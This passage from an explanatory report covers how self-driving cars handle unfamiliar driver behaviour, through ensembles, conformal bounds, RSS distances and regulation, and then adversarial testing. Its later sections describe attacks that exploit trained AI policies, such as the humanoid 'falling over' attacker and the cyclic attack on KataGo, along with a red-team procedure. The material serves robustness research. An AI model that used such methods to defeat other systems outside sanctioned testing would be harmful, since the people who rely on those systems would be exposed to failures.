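| 90–99% | push in | push in |

Raising the upper limit from 95% to 99% changes the average-case decision, even though the most difficult drivers stay the same. The car would then push in even in a city where only 80% of drivers yield. Worst-case training depends only on the lower limit. If the team simulates drivers who never yield, the car will always wait, and in dense traffic it may never merge.

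A small number of erratic drivers can have the same effect. Suppose 95% of ordinary drivers yield and the team adds some drivers who never yield. If the added drivers make up 5% of the traffic, about 90% of all drivers yield and pushing in is still the better choice. If they make up 10%, only 85.5% yield and the car should wait. The share of erratic drivers the designer chooses can therefore determine whether the car pushes in or waits.

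The reward formula can matter as much as the range of weights. In Gigaflow, the collision penalty is the driver's random weight plus a tenth of its speed in metres per second. Even a driver with a weight of zero loses 1 point in a crash at 10 m/s, as much as it gains by reaching a goal. In the simulator for Tartu, Sisask and colleagues instead multiply the weight by a term that grows with speed, so a driver with a weight of zero receives no direct penalty for crashing.

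The limits should therefore be based on measurements where possible. A team could use the lowest and highest yielding rates it has recorded in comparable situations across several cities, with some allowance for sampling error, and report how changing those limits affects the policy's decisions.

### Recognising types of driver

A policy that adjusts to the drivers it meets can act differently across the range. If it could detect that it was in the 95% city, it would push in and recover the 0.65 per merge, while still waiting in the 80% city.

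A car can also gain by telling drivers apart within a city. Suppose drivers yield 80% of the time overall, but there are two equally common types, one that yields 98% of the time and one that yields 62% of the time. Pushing in is worth 0.78 with the first type and −3.18 with the second. A car that always waits gets −0.2 per merge. One that recognises the types perfectly pushes in only with the first and averages 0.29. If it is right 90% of the time for each type, it still averages 0.09. Below about 75% accuracy, it would do better to always wait, because pushing in with the second type loses so much.

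A policy usually needs memory to gather enough evidence to recognise another driver's type. Gigaflow's network has none, so it reacts only to the current scene. In one scripted test, it turned left when an oncoming car yielded and gave way when the car kept going. Reacting this way is enough when the other driver's behaviour becomes clear in time, but the network has no record that a driver refused to let someone in a few seconds ago. It also receives no information about turn signals.

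A policy can recognize only the types of driver included in its training. The policies described earlier that estimated each driver's type were trained and tested on the same two types. A network trained only on courteous and aggressive drivers has to treat a new driver as some mixture of the two. A driver who keeps a long distance, brakes gently and lets others merge would look courteous, but might still make a Pittsburgh left, turning ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green.

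## Noticing unfamiliar behaviour in operation and falling back safely

Even a car trained on a wide variety of drivers will eventually meet some who behave in ways its developers did not foresee. Its software may be able to detect that its forecasts have become unreliable, or update its estimate of how local people drive. Both take time, and the first bad forecast may come at a busy junction. The car therefore also needs safety margins that keep it safe when a forecast is wrong.

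### Using disagreement as an alarm

A single neural network produces a forecast for any scene, familiar or not, often with high confidence. A common remedy is an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same recordings but started from different random settings. The networks tend to agree in situations the recordings cover well and extrapolate differently elsewhere, so the spread of their forecasts serves as a measure of uncertainty.

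Robust imitative planning, which the Oxford group OATML introduced in 2020, uses an ensemble both to choose a path and to raise an alarm. Each network $k$ learns from demonstrations to estimate $q_k(y \mid x)$, the likelihood that an expert would drive path $y$ in scene $x$. The planner then looks for the path whose lowest score is highest:

$$y^*=\arg\max_y\,\min_k\,\log q_k(y\mid x)$$

A further term favours paths that end near the destination. A milder version of the method uses the average score instead of the lowest. Suppose three networks score the plausibility of two paths, giving the first −1, −12 and −9, and the second −3, −4 and −3. A planner using only the first network would choose the first path. Robust imitative planning chooses the second, because its lowest score (−4) is higher than the first path's (−12).

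The car uses the variance of the scores for its chosen path to detect unfamiliar behaviour. In this invented example, the variance is 0.2 for the second path and 21.6 for the first. When the variance exceeds a threshold, the car asks a human driver to take over, records what the driver does and trains on it.

To test the method, OATML built a benchmark called CARNOVEL in the CARLA simulator. The planners learned from CARLA's autopilot in one town, then drove in situations that the town did not contain. The table gives the percentage of trips they completed without an infraction.

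| Task | Single network | Ensemble, average score | Ensemble, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74 | 84 | 87 |
| Hills | 70 | 98 | 88 |
| Roundabouts | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| Busy town | 47 | 65 | 63 |

OATML also collected 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash and checked the uncertainty four seconds before it. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the single network's likelihood was not. On the hardest tasks, success rose as the car received more demonstrations, though OATML warn that updating this way needs many examples and is prone to catastrophic forgetting.

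Most CARNOVEL tasks change the road but not the other drivers. In the busy town, an older planner without an ensemble also completed 65% of trips, though it had the advantage of reading the exact state of the scene from the simulator. CARNOVEL is therefore good evidence that disagreement within an ensemble can reveal an unfamiliar road, but weak evidence that it can reveal unfamiliar drivers.

### Whether the alarm works in real traffic

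Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, tried the same approach on 600,000 scenes recorded by self-driving cars from the Russian company Yandex. The networks trained on dry days in Moscow. The shifted test set came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and included rain and snow. With five networks, the average forecasting error, weighted by the model's confidence in each path, rose from 1.03 m on familiar data to 1.30 m on the shifted set.

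The ensemble's uncertainty scores barely distinguished shifted scenes from familiar ones. Malinin and colleagues measured detection by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen shifted scene gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and the methods scored between 49% and 53%.

The same scores were much better at identifying difficult scenes. Malinin and colleagues replaced forecasts with the true outcomes, starting with the most uncertain, and tracked how the total error fell. The error averaged over this process was 0.26 m, compared with about 0.54 m, half the full error, if the uncertainty had carried no information. So the scores helped identify scenes that were hard to forecast, but Moscow has many such scenes too. Malinin and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that traffic is highly uncertain everywhere.

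*Forecasting the Past* raised detection on this benchmark to 71%, from 57% for the best earlier method it lists. A car cannot check a forecast until the future arrives, so the method splits the motion already observed into two halves and has an added network forecast the second from the first. It then calculates how much the error would change the network's last layer if the network were still learning, and treats a large change as a sign of unfamiliar behaviour. The size of the error alone detected almost nothing, at 51%.

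A detector that scores 71% is still a weak alarm. If its outputs for familiar and unfamiliar scenes form two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar scenes would catch only about 19% of unfamiliar ones. The researchers also removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from another dataset's training recordings and used them as the unfamiliar cases. Detection scores were 70% to 79%, but the unfamiliar scenes often produced weaker pushes than familiar ones, the reverse of the result on Shifts. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. An engineer who set the threshold before deployment would not know whether to flag scenes above or below it.

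The method did better at predicting crashes in a simple simulator. At intersections, it separated collisions from safe driving one second before impact with a score of 96%, compared with 64% to 68% for the alternatives. A car can start braking in that second but often can't stop.

After an alarm, the software needs a fallback. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, trained a second network to choose, for each road user, between a learned forecast and a simple rule that everyone keeps their current velocity. When they moved the system between Waymo's recordings and the Argoverse dataset without retraining, the combination predicted better than either method alone. But the simple rule also assumes something about how road users behave. It predicts that a car waiting to turn left will stay where it is, which is the mistake that MIT's Talos made about Cornell's creeping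 car in 2007.

### When every network is confident and wrong

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble shows where training data were scarce, but not whether plentiful data came from the wrong population. Five networks trained where left-turning drivers wait for oncoming traffic would all confidently predict that a driver about to make a Pittsburgh left will wait too, and adding more networks trained on the same drivers would not help.

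A system can detect unfamiliar behaviour by comparing its forecasts with what other drivers then do. If the model gives a 5% chance that the opposite driver will turn at once, and that forecast is accurate, two such turns in five encounters would happen only about 2% of the time. The system has to make this comparison separately for each manoeuvre, because an average over all traffic would dilute the errors with thousands of correct forecasts for cars following their lanes.

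This evidence comes only after a car has unexpectedly crossed another's path, perhaps the automated car's own. The automated car can reduce the risk by learning from encounters it isn't involved in, such as those it sees while waiting at a red light, and by doing most of this learning while a safety driver is still on board.

### Error bounds calibrated on recent data

Much recent work uses conformal prediction, which turns a record of past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose a team measures how far off each of 1,000 forecasts was, and the 901st smallest error is 2 m. The next error will then be no more than 2 m with a probability of at least 90%, so the planner can stay more than 2 m from each predicted position. The guarantee holds however the forecasting network works, but only if the new case and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no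 statistical difference.

When that condition holds, the method works as intended. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) used calibration to bring the share of outcomes inside the bounds close to the 95% target on held-out highway data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested a case where the condition fails. It used recordings from Boston and Singapore and forecast each vehicle's position six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and heading. Bounds calibrated on vehicles driving straight, with a target of 90%, covered only 67% of turning vehicles.

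In that study, moving between the two cities barely changed the forecast error. In one city 90% of forecasts were off by no more than 23.9 m, and in the other by no more than 23.7 m. This gives little reassurance, because a circle with a radius of 24 m spans a whole junction, and a forecaster that crude would miss most turns anywhere. An overall bound can also hold while forecasts of one manoeuvre are badly wrong. If one forecast in 100 concerns a driver about to make a Pittsburgh left, and all of those fall outside the bound, the share of forecasts within it drops only from 90% to about 89%.

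The team can widen the bounds to allow for a shift. In the turning experiment, adding 8 m brought coverage back to 92%, with a radius of about 31 m. But the paper points out that every such correction, including the 8 m, requires the team to assume how large the shift is, which they don't know for a new city.

Another option is to adjust the bounds during operation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses a version that changes its error rate each time it sees the true outcome. In its usual form the rule is

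$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-e_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the target share of misses, $e_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. The software uses $\alpha_t$ to calculate the next bound, and a smaller value gives a wider one. With a target of 10%, one miss widens the bound as much as nine successes narrow it. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, object that this guarantees only an average over time. The bound could be too wide on every quiet stretch and too narrow at every left turn, yet still meet its target.

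Rahaman and colleagues instead tie the bounds to something the car can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model learns how forecasting errors vary with that quantity and produces artificial errors to match current conditions. They tested the method in a simulated corridor with two other moving agents, using the agents' average sideways speed as the observable quantity. The car collided frequently when it used fixed bounds and a plan made once at the start. With the adjusted bounds and an extra margin for the model's own inaccuracy, it met its 90% target in all ten test settings. The method has trouble with a local custom when nothing observable changes with it. Traffic density does not reveal the Pittsburgh driver's intention, for example, although the name of the city could serve as the observable quantity once a team has local data.

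### When the bounds change what people do

Calibration becomes circular if people react to the car. A wide bound makes the car drive cautiously, people respond to that caution, and the errors that the team collected earlier no longer reflect how people behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. When the bounds were calibrated only once, the share of pedestrian paths inside them fell to nearly zero. The guarantee no longer held, although this did not necessarily mean collisions, since the unexpected movement was away from the car.

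The repair starts with a bound wide enough for any plan the car might follow. The car drives with it, collects new data, and narrows the bound by a limited step, leaving room for how much the pedestrian's behaviour could change in response to the next plan. In the simulation, the bound settled at about 0.78 m and coverage stayed on target throughout. The calculation needs a known limit on how strongly people react, which replaces the assumption about what pedestrians do. Each round also used 1,000 runs, which are easy to simulate but would be slow to collect on a street.

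Related methods recalibrate repeatedly without that safeguard. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) reports success rates up to 9.6% higher than other conformal methods in simulations with two or three agents. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) simulates how a crowd would respond to a robot's latest plan, because people react differently to robots than to one another and collecting enough real encounters is impractical. This approach depends on the simulated pedestrians reacting as local people would.

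### How fast a car can learn from encounters

If the developers have foreseen which habit might differ, the car can estimate it directly. In the merging example, suppose the car does not know whether it is in a city where 95% of drivers yield or one where 80% do, and considers both equally likely. The first driver refuses. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this is the 80% city becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.20}{0.5\times0.20+0.5\times0.05}=0.8$$

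Refusals are four times as common in the 80% city, so one refusal is strong evidence for that city. Yielding is common in both cities, so each yield multiplies the odds in favour of the 95% city by only $0.95/0.80$, or about 1.19, and it takes about eight yields to offset one refusal.

Pushing in is better than waiting only if the expected yielding rate is above 89.1%. At even odds the expected rate is 87.5%, so the car should wait. Three yields in a row would bring the rate just above the threshold. If the first driver refuses, the car needs eleven yields after that to cross it.

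The starting odds can matter as much as the evidence. If nine in ten of the cities where the company operates have the 95% yielding rate, the car might start out 90% confident that this one does too. After one refusal it still expects a yielding rate of 90.4%, so it pushes in again. It waits only after a second refusal, and each refusal may mean hard braking or contact.

The car needs about 25 to 35 encounters on average to go from even odds to being 95% sure which city it is in. At two difficult merges an hour, that takes more than 12 hours of driving. A fleet of 50 cars that shared its observations would collect enough encounters in about 20 minutes. These figures assume that nobody yields on purpose to mislead the car and that encounters are independent, but several merges into the same traffic jam are not independent.

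A car that always waits also gets no evidence about whether anyone would have let it in. It can observe human drivers merging, but people may treat an automated car differently. A better test is for the car to indicate and move slightly towards the lane line, while it still has room to abandon the merge, and check whether the gap opens.

The car can also learn only about habits that its model includes, so revising a yielding rate will not teach it the Pittsburgh left.

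### Distances that do not depend on a forecast

The remaining protection is to keep enough distance that the car can stop in time, whatever the driver ahead does within stated limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), working at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed rules of this kind, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argue that test mileage can't prove a car safe enough, because showing that its fatality rate is a thousand times lower than a human driver's would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

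RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It does not promise that nobody will hit the car, which is impossible in traffic. For a car following another, *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum safe distance as

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

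Here $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ that of the front car. The formula supposes that the front car suddenly brakes at $b_f$, the hardest braking assumed possible. The rear car accelerates at $a$ for its whole response time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $b_r$. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before stopping, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. (If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.)

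Suppose two cars are travelling at 10 m/s, one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², covering 20.4 m in total before it stops. If the front car can brake at 6 m/s², it stops in 8.3 m and the safe distance is 12.0 m. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 6.3 m and the safe distance rises to 14.1 m.

The formula contains some slack. Suppose the rear car keeps a 12.0 m gap and the driver ahead does brake at 8 m/s². It can still avoid a collision by braking at 4.6 m/s² instead of 4, which most cars can manage on a dry road. It may not be able to brake that hard on ice, so $b_r$ has to reflect the weather and the road surface.

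When the distance is too short, RSS requires a "proper response", which for the rear car means braking until the distance is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves mathematically that this response prevents collisions between cars in the same lane, provided they stay within the assumed limits. When two cars approach head-on, both must respond. Under Mobileye's rules, right of way is also given, not taken, so in Pittsburgh a car going straight must brake for a driver who turns across its path, if it still can.

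None of this requires predicting what the other driver intends. The limits, particularly $b_f$, still depend on assumptions about how drivers behave, and the proof does not cover a driver who brakes harder than $b_f$.

### Who decides what is reasonably foreseeable

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, addresses how developers should choose such limits. It covers common situations such as following, oncoming traffic, crossing paths and pedestrians hidden from view. For each, it lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include, such as their hardest braking, highest speed or longest reaction time. The assumptions must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which is narrower than everything physically possible.

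The standard lets the developer choose the numbers unless a regulator does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise wrote that RSS's values would have to come out of discussions with regulators. Whether a behaviour is foreseeable depends on the place. Someone who has driven in Pittsburgh for a week would foresee the Pittsburgh left, but a developer who relied on the traffic code would leave it out.

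UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, is an example of a regulator choosing the numbers. It requires the car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is greater than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6}+0.35\ \text{seconds}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. At a difference of 5 m/s, this is 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 m. The requirement applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and that car keeps its forward speed. The same values apply in every country that uses the regulation, however its people drive.

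A developer choosing a value can start from local recordings. If none of 3,000 independent braking events exceeds 6 m/s², the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than one event in 1,000 does. The developer still has to judge whether one in 1,000 is rare enough, which depends on how much risk is acceptable.

Choosing a very high limit for safety reduces the traffic a road can carry. If every 4.5 m car in a lane moving at 10 m/s kept a gap of 14.1 m instead of 12.0 m, the lane would carry about 11% fewer vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving also confuses human drivers and blocks traffic. Cut-ins would add to the delay. In the Waymo data described earlier, drivers who cut in left a median gap of about 7.6 m. At 50 km/h, with the values above and the other car 7 km/h faster, RSS would require about 14 m. If those measurements are right, an ordinary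 American lane change would leave the autonomous car with about half the distance RSS requires, and it would have to slow down.

### Staying within limits, stopping and asking for help

Companies can also restrict where the car drives. An operational design domain based on roads and weather can still include unfamiliar driving habits, so a team can also exclude particular manoeuvres until it has measured local behaviour. In Pittsburgh, it could route the car away from junctions where oncoming drivers turn left without their own signal phase. California requires companies to declare the domain when they apply to deploy driverless cars, and to design the cars so that they cannot drive autonomously outside it. Under a 2021 German law, a state authority approves the specific area where a driverless vehicle may operate.

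When the car can't continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a safe place. Regulation 157 assumes a person is in the driving seat. The system first asks that person to take over and normally allows at least ten seconds. If the person doesn't respond, the system slows the car in its lane with the hazard lights on, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The German law covers vehicles with no driver and requires them to reach a minimal risk condition by themselves.

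Whether stopping is safe also depends on how other drivers behave. A driver following at half a second's headway, as the fitted Pittsburgh and Las Vegas drivers did, has little time to react when the car ahead brakes for no visible reason. A car that stops in a lane of moving traffic also forces everyone behind it to merge. An alarm that goes off too easily therefore creates danger. A sensible first reaction to mild uncertainty is to slow down gently and increase the gap.

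Remote staff can help once the car has slowed or stopped. California requires a communication link between a driverless car and a remote operator. German law requires a human "technical supervisor", who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre that it proposes. A person watching through the car's cameras may recognise at once that the driver opposite is waving the car through, or that nobody will let it merge before the rush hour ends. Remote staff can't help when another driver turns across the car's path half a second after the light changes, so the car then has to rely on its speed, its distance from the other vehicle and its brakes.

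## Testing against opponents who search for weaknesses

Safety margins and alarms help with drivers whose unfamiliar habits are unrelated to the car's weaknesses. An opponent who wants the system to fail can study it first and then choose the behaviour it handles worst, so a team can no longer learn what to expect by sampling a population. A policy can beat almost everyone and still lose nearly every game to one particular opponent. Most of the evidence comes from board games and simulated contests, where researchers can play thousands of games and the winner is clear.

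### Exploitability

The exploitability of a policy is how much it can lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let $v(\pi,\mu)$ be the average result of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\mu$, and let $v^*$ be the best average result that any policy can guarantee. The exploitability of $\pi$ is then

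$$v^*-\min_{\mu}v(\pi,\mu)$$

(If the two players have different roles, the definition averages over both.)

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the game's value $v^*$ is zero. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent always plays | Policy wins | Policy loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
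| Paper | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Scissors | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |

An opponent who mixes the three gets a weighted average of these results, so no opponent can do better than always playing paper, and the policy's exploitability is 0.25. Every policy breaks even on average against an opponent who plays all three equally often. This includes the policy of always playing rock, which has an exploitability of 1, so a test against that opponent can't show how exploitable a policy is. Against people who favour scissors, the half-rock policy would win on average.

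Go has roughly $10^{170}$ decision points, so nobody can calculate a policy's exploitability exactly. Any opponent that a tester finds gives a lower bound, since the best possible opponent must do at least as well. The tester can freeze the policy so that it becomes part of the opponent's environment, then use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for a best response.

Timbers and colleagues also point out that a strong chess program that loses only to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because both can lose every game. They therefore suggest recording how much training an attacker needs as well.

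### Winning by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers to beat victims in contests between simulated humanoid robots. The victims had already trained by self-play against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million steps against a victim whose network was frozen. They could observe the victim's actions but not the inside of its network, and were rewarded only for winning.

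In one contest, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. A blocker trained to exploit the runner's weaknesses won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner lost its balance or went off course without interference.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. This "masked" runner won 99% of contests against the attacker, although it did worse than before against an ordinary blocker. The attacker had therefore won by affecting what the runner saw, since its body did little to block the runner's path.

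Behaving strangely was usually not enough to beat a victim. Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time in this contest and in sumo wrestling, though they won 30% to 50% of the time as goalkeepers in a penalty shootout. Most of these victims would have passed a test against a few odd opponents. Even attackers trained to exploit their victims didn't always succeed. In humanoid sumo, where falling over means losing at once, they learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle the kneeling attacker in 88% of contests, but against two other victims the attackers won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did.

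### Beating superhuman Go programs

The humanoids were not especially capable, so their weakness might have come from poor training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried the approach on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learns by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search improves both by exploring continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and a few thousand visits make KataGo much stronger than any human.

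The attacker's design was similar to KataGo's, but it started from a random network and trained only on games against frozen versions of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required the ability to run the network on any position without seeing its weights, which the researchers call gray-box access. The attacker began with weaker, earlier versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it won often enough.

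The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

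The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Even at ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, the attack won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

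The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The attacker also won 6.1% of games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo, without training against either.

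### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's self-play games from hand-made cyclic positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others. One was nine rounds of attack and retraining. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how new attacks performed.

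| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move by the program | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
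| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating board positions then forbids it from recapturing. This weakness was new, but most of the attacks were variants of the original ring. Humans find the variants similar and about equally easy to counter, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next.

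The defences made attacking harder. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website with the game records, the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network won 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker in the table fell from 81% to 4% when its victim's search rose to 4,096 visits. The ninth-round attacker still won 42% at 65,536 visits, so more search does not reliably stop every attack.

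### Where Go programs stand now

KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that after training on more hand-made examples, KataGo correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because groups can differ in size, shape and surroundings in too many combinations for examples to cover.

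KataGo's main training run began switching to transformer networks in August 2026, according to its training site. The new networks are stronger than their predecessors, but their ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, and nobody appears to have published a test of them against newly trained attackers. The vision transformer's 78% loss rate is a reason not to assume the new design has fixed the problem, although that network was much weaker than the new ones.

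A human professional also beat KataGo in a public match in July 2026. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game and won the next two, according to 강 (2026) in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. In the second game, Shin tried to shrink the open area of the board and protect his lead. This is an ordinary way to use a handicap, so the result provides evidence about KataGo's general strength but little about its exploitability.

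### Why strength and self-play did not protect them

The less often a mistake comes up, the less it affects training or results in ordinary play. If a program misjudges a type of position that arises in one self-play game in 10,000, correcting the fault would improve its win rate by only 0.01 percentage points, even if it loses every such game. Training therefore does little to correct it. An attacker who can steer the game into that type of position can make it arise every time.

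In Wu's account, the cyclic weakness in Go probably arises because the network extrapolates from ordinary groups to groups that loop back on themselves, which are rare in self-play. A group survives if it has enough protected empty points, called eyes. Players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by counting how many of its four diagonal neighbours the opponent controls, but this method fails for a group that loops back on itself. More search helps only to a degree, because the search relies on the same network to evaluate positions.

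In theory, self-play should remove such weaknesses. In two-player zero-sum games, idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither side can improve on alone. An equilibrium policy has zero exploitability. In one such form, fictitious play, each player repeatedly finds an exact best response to the average of the other's past play.

Real programs do not meet these conditions. Finding an exact best response in Go is impossible, so training makes small improvements using positions from the program's own games. If neither copy builds rings, neither learns to attack them, and training can stabilize without finding a response that would badly beat the program. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause, having ruled out the convolutional network as the only one.

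Training only against the latest copy of itself can also make a system go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always learns to beat the latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Other researchers had argued that such circles fade in games like Go as players become more skilled. But KataGo, which beats professionals, loses to the cyclic attacker, which in turn loses to amateurs.

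### Training with a pool of opponents

One remedy is to keep a varied pool of opponents and add new ones that target the current policy's weaknesses. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Vinyals and colleagues described in 2019, did this for the strategy game StarCraft II with a training league. Its main agents played one another and earlier versions of the league's players, and were matched more often with opponents that tended to beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Frozen copies of the exploiters stayed in the league, so a main agent that forgot how to beat them would lose games.

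Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, turn the same idea into a general algorithm. For a game in which both sides have the same role, it works as follows:

1. Start with a pool containing one policy, which can be random.
2. Play every policy in the pool against every other and record the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game and calculate a mixture of policies to play in it, usually its Nash equilibrium.
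4. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy that does as well as possible against that mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the pool and return to step 2. Stop when the new policy gains almost nothing.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the pool starts with only "always rock", to which the best response is paper. With rock and paper in the pool, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the next response is scissors. Once the pool contains all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response can do better against that mix, so the algorithm stops. Training against the latest copy would have kept cycling through the three moves.

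Step 4 takes the most computation because every round needs a full training run. If each response in Go took as much computation as the cyclic attack, 50 rounds would take about 111,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor, around seven times the computation used to train KataGo itself. Fifty policies also make 1,225 pairings to play in step 2. The stopping rule works only if step 4 finds a good response. If training gets stuck, the gain appears to be zero and the algorithm stops with the weakness still there.

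The same problem affects a league's exploiters. Wang and colleagues think methods that use populations of agents may be more robust than self-play, though they would require more computation. They did not test this in Go.

### Retraining on the attacks found

A remedy that sounds easier is to find an attack, train against it, and repeat. Tseng and colleagues did this for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. Its training stopped when its win rate levelled off. The attacker then trained against the new defender until it won most games at a set amount of search or ran out of compute.

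Defenders quickly learned to beat the attacker they trained against, winning more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and they could usually still beat earlier ones. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Gleave and colleagues saw the same pattern in the humanoid contests. Retraining stopped one attacker, but repeating the search found another that won by physically getting in the way.

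Retraining against a weak attacker can also give false confidence. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to keep their balance, warns that an attacker rewarded only for the victim's losses may stop improving, so the victim learns to resist only that weak attacker. Its method instead rewards the attacker for causing safety failures such as falls.

Faster searches would allow more rounds and more variety. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which a policy does badly and keeps a varied collection of them. Because it doesn't train an attacker, it is much faster than the Go attacks, but an opponent would still have to be able to create those situations.

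Training a road vehicle to resist attackers may also make it worse at ordinary driving. For example, a car trained for drivers who never yield always waits to merge, as described earlier. Go doesn't require this trade-off in principle, because perfect play beats both ordinary opponents and attackers.

### A test procedure

The team should first decide what counts as a failure. In driving, unlike in Go, even the best policy can be exploitable, because a driver willing to crash can hit almost any car. A search without limits would mostly find such collisions. The team can restrict the simulated attacker to physically possible and plausible behaviour, and count only failures that a competent human driver would have avoided. Tseng and colleagues apply a similar standard to Go programs, which should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid.

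The attacking side should have at least as much access to the system as a real attacker could get, and preferably more, because a failed search is more informative when the attacker had more access. A reasonable minimum is to let it query the frozen policy on any input. Secrecy is weak protection, because an attacker can practise on a similar system and then use the same method on the real one, as people did with the cyclic attack. A separate team should run the search, and it must test the exact version of the policy that will go into use, with the same amount of computation per decision.

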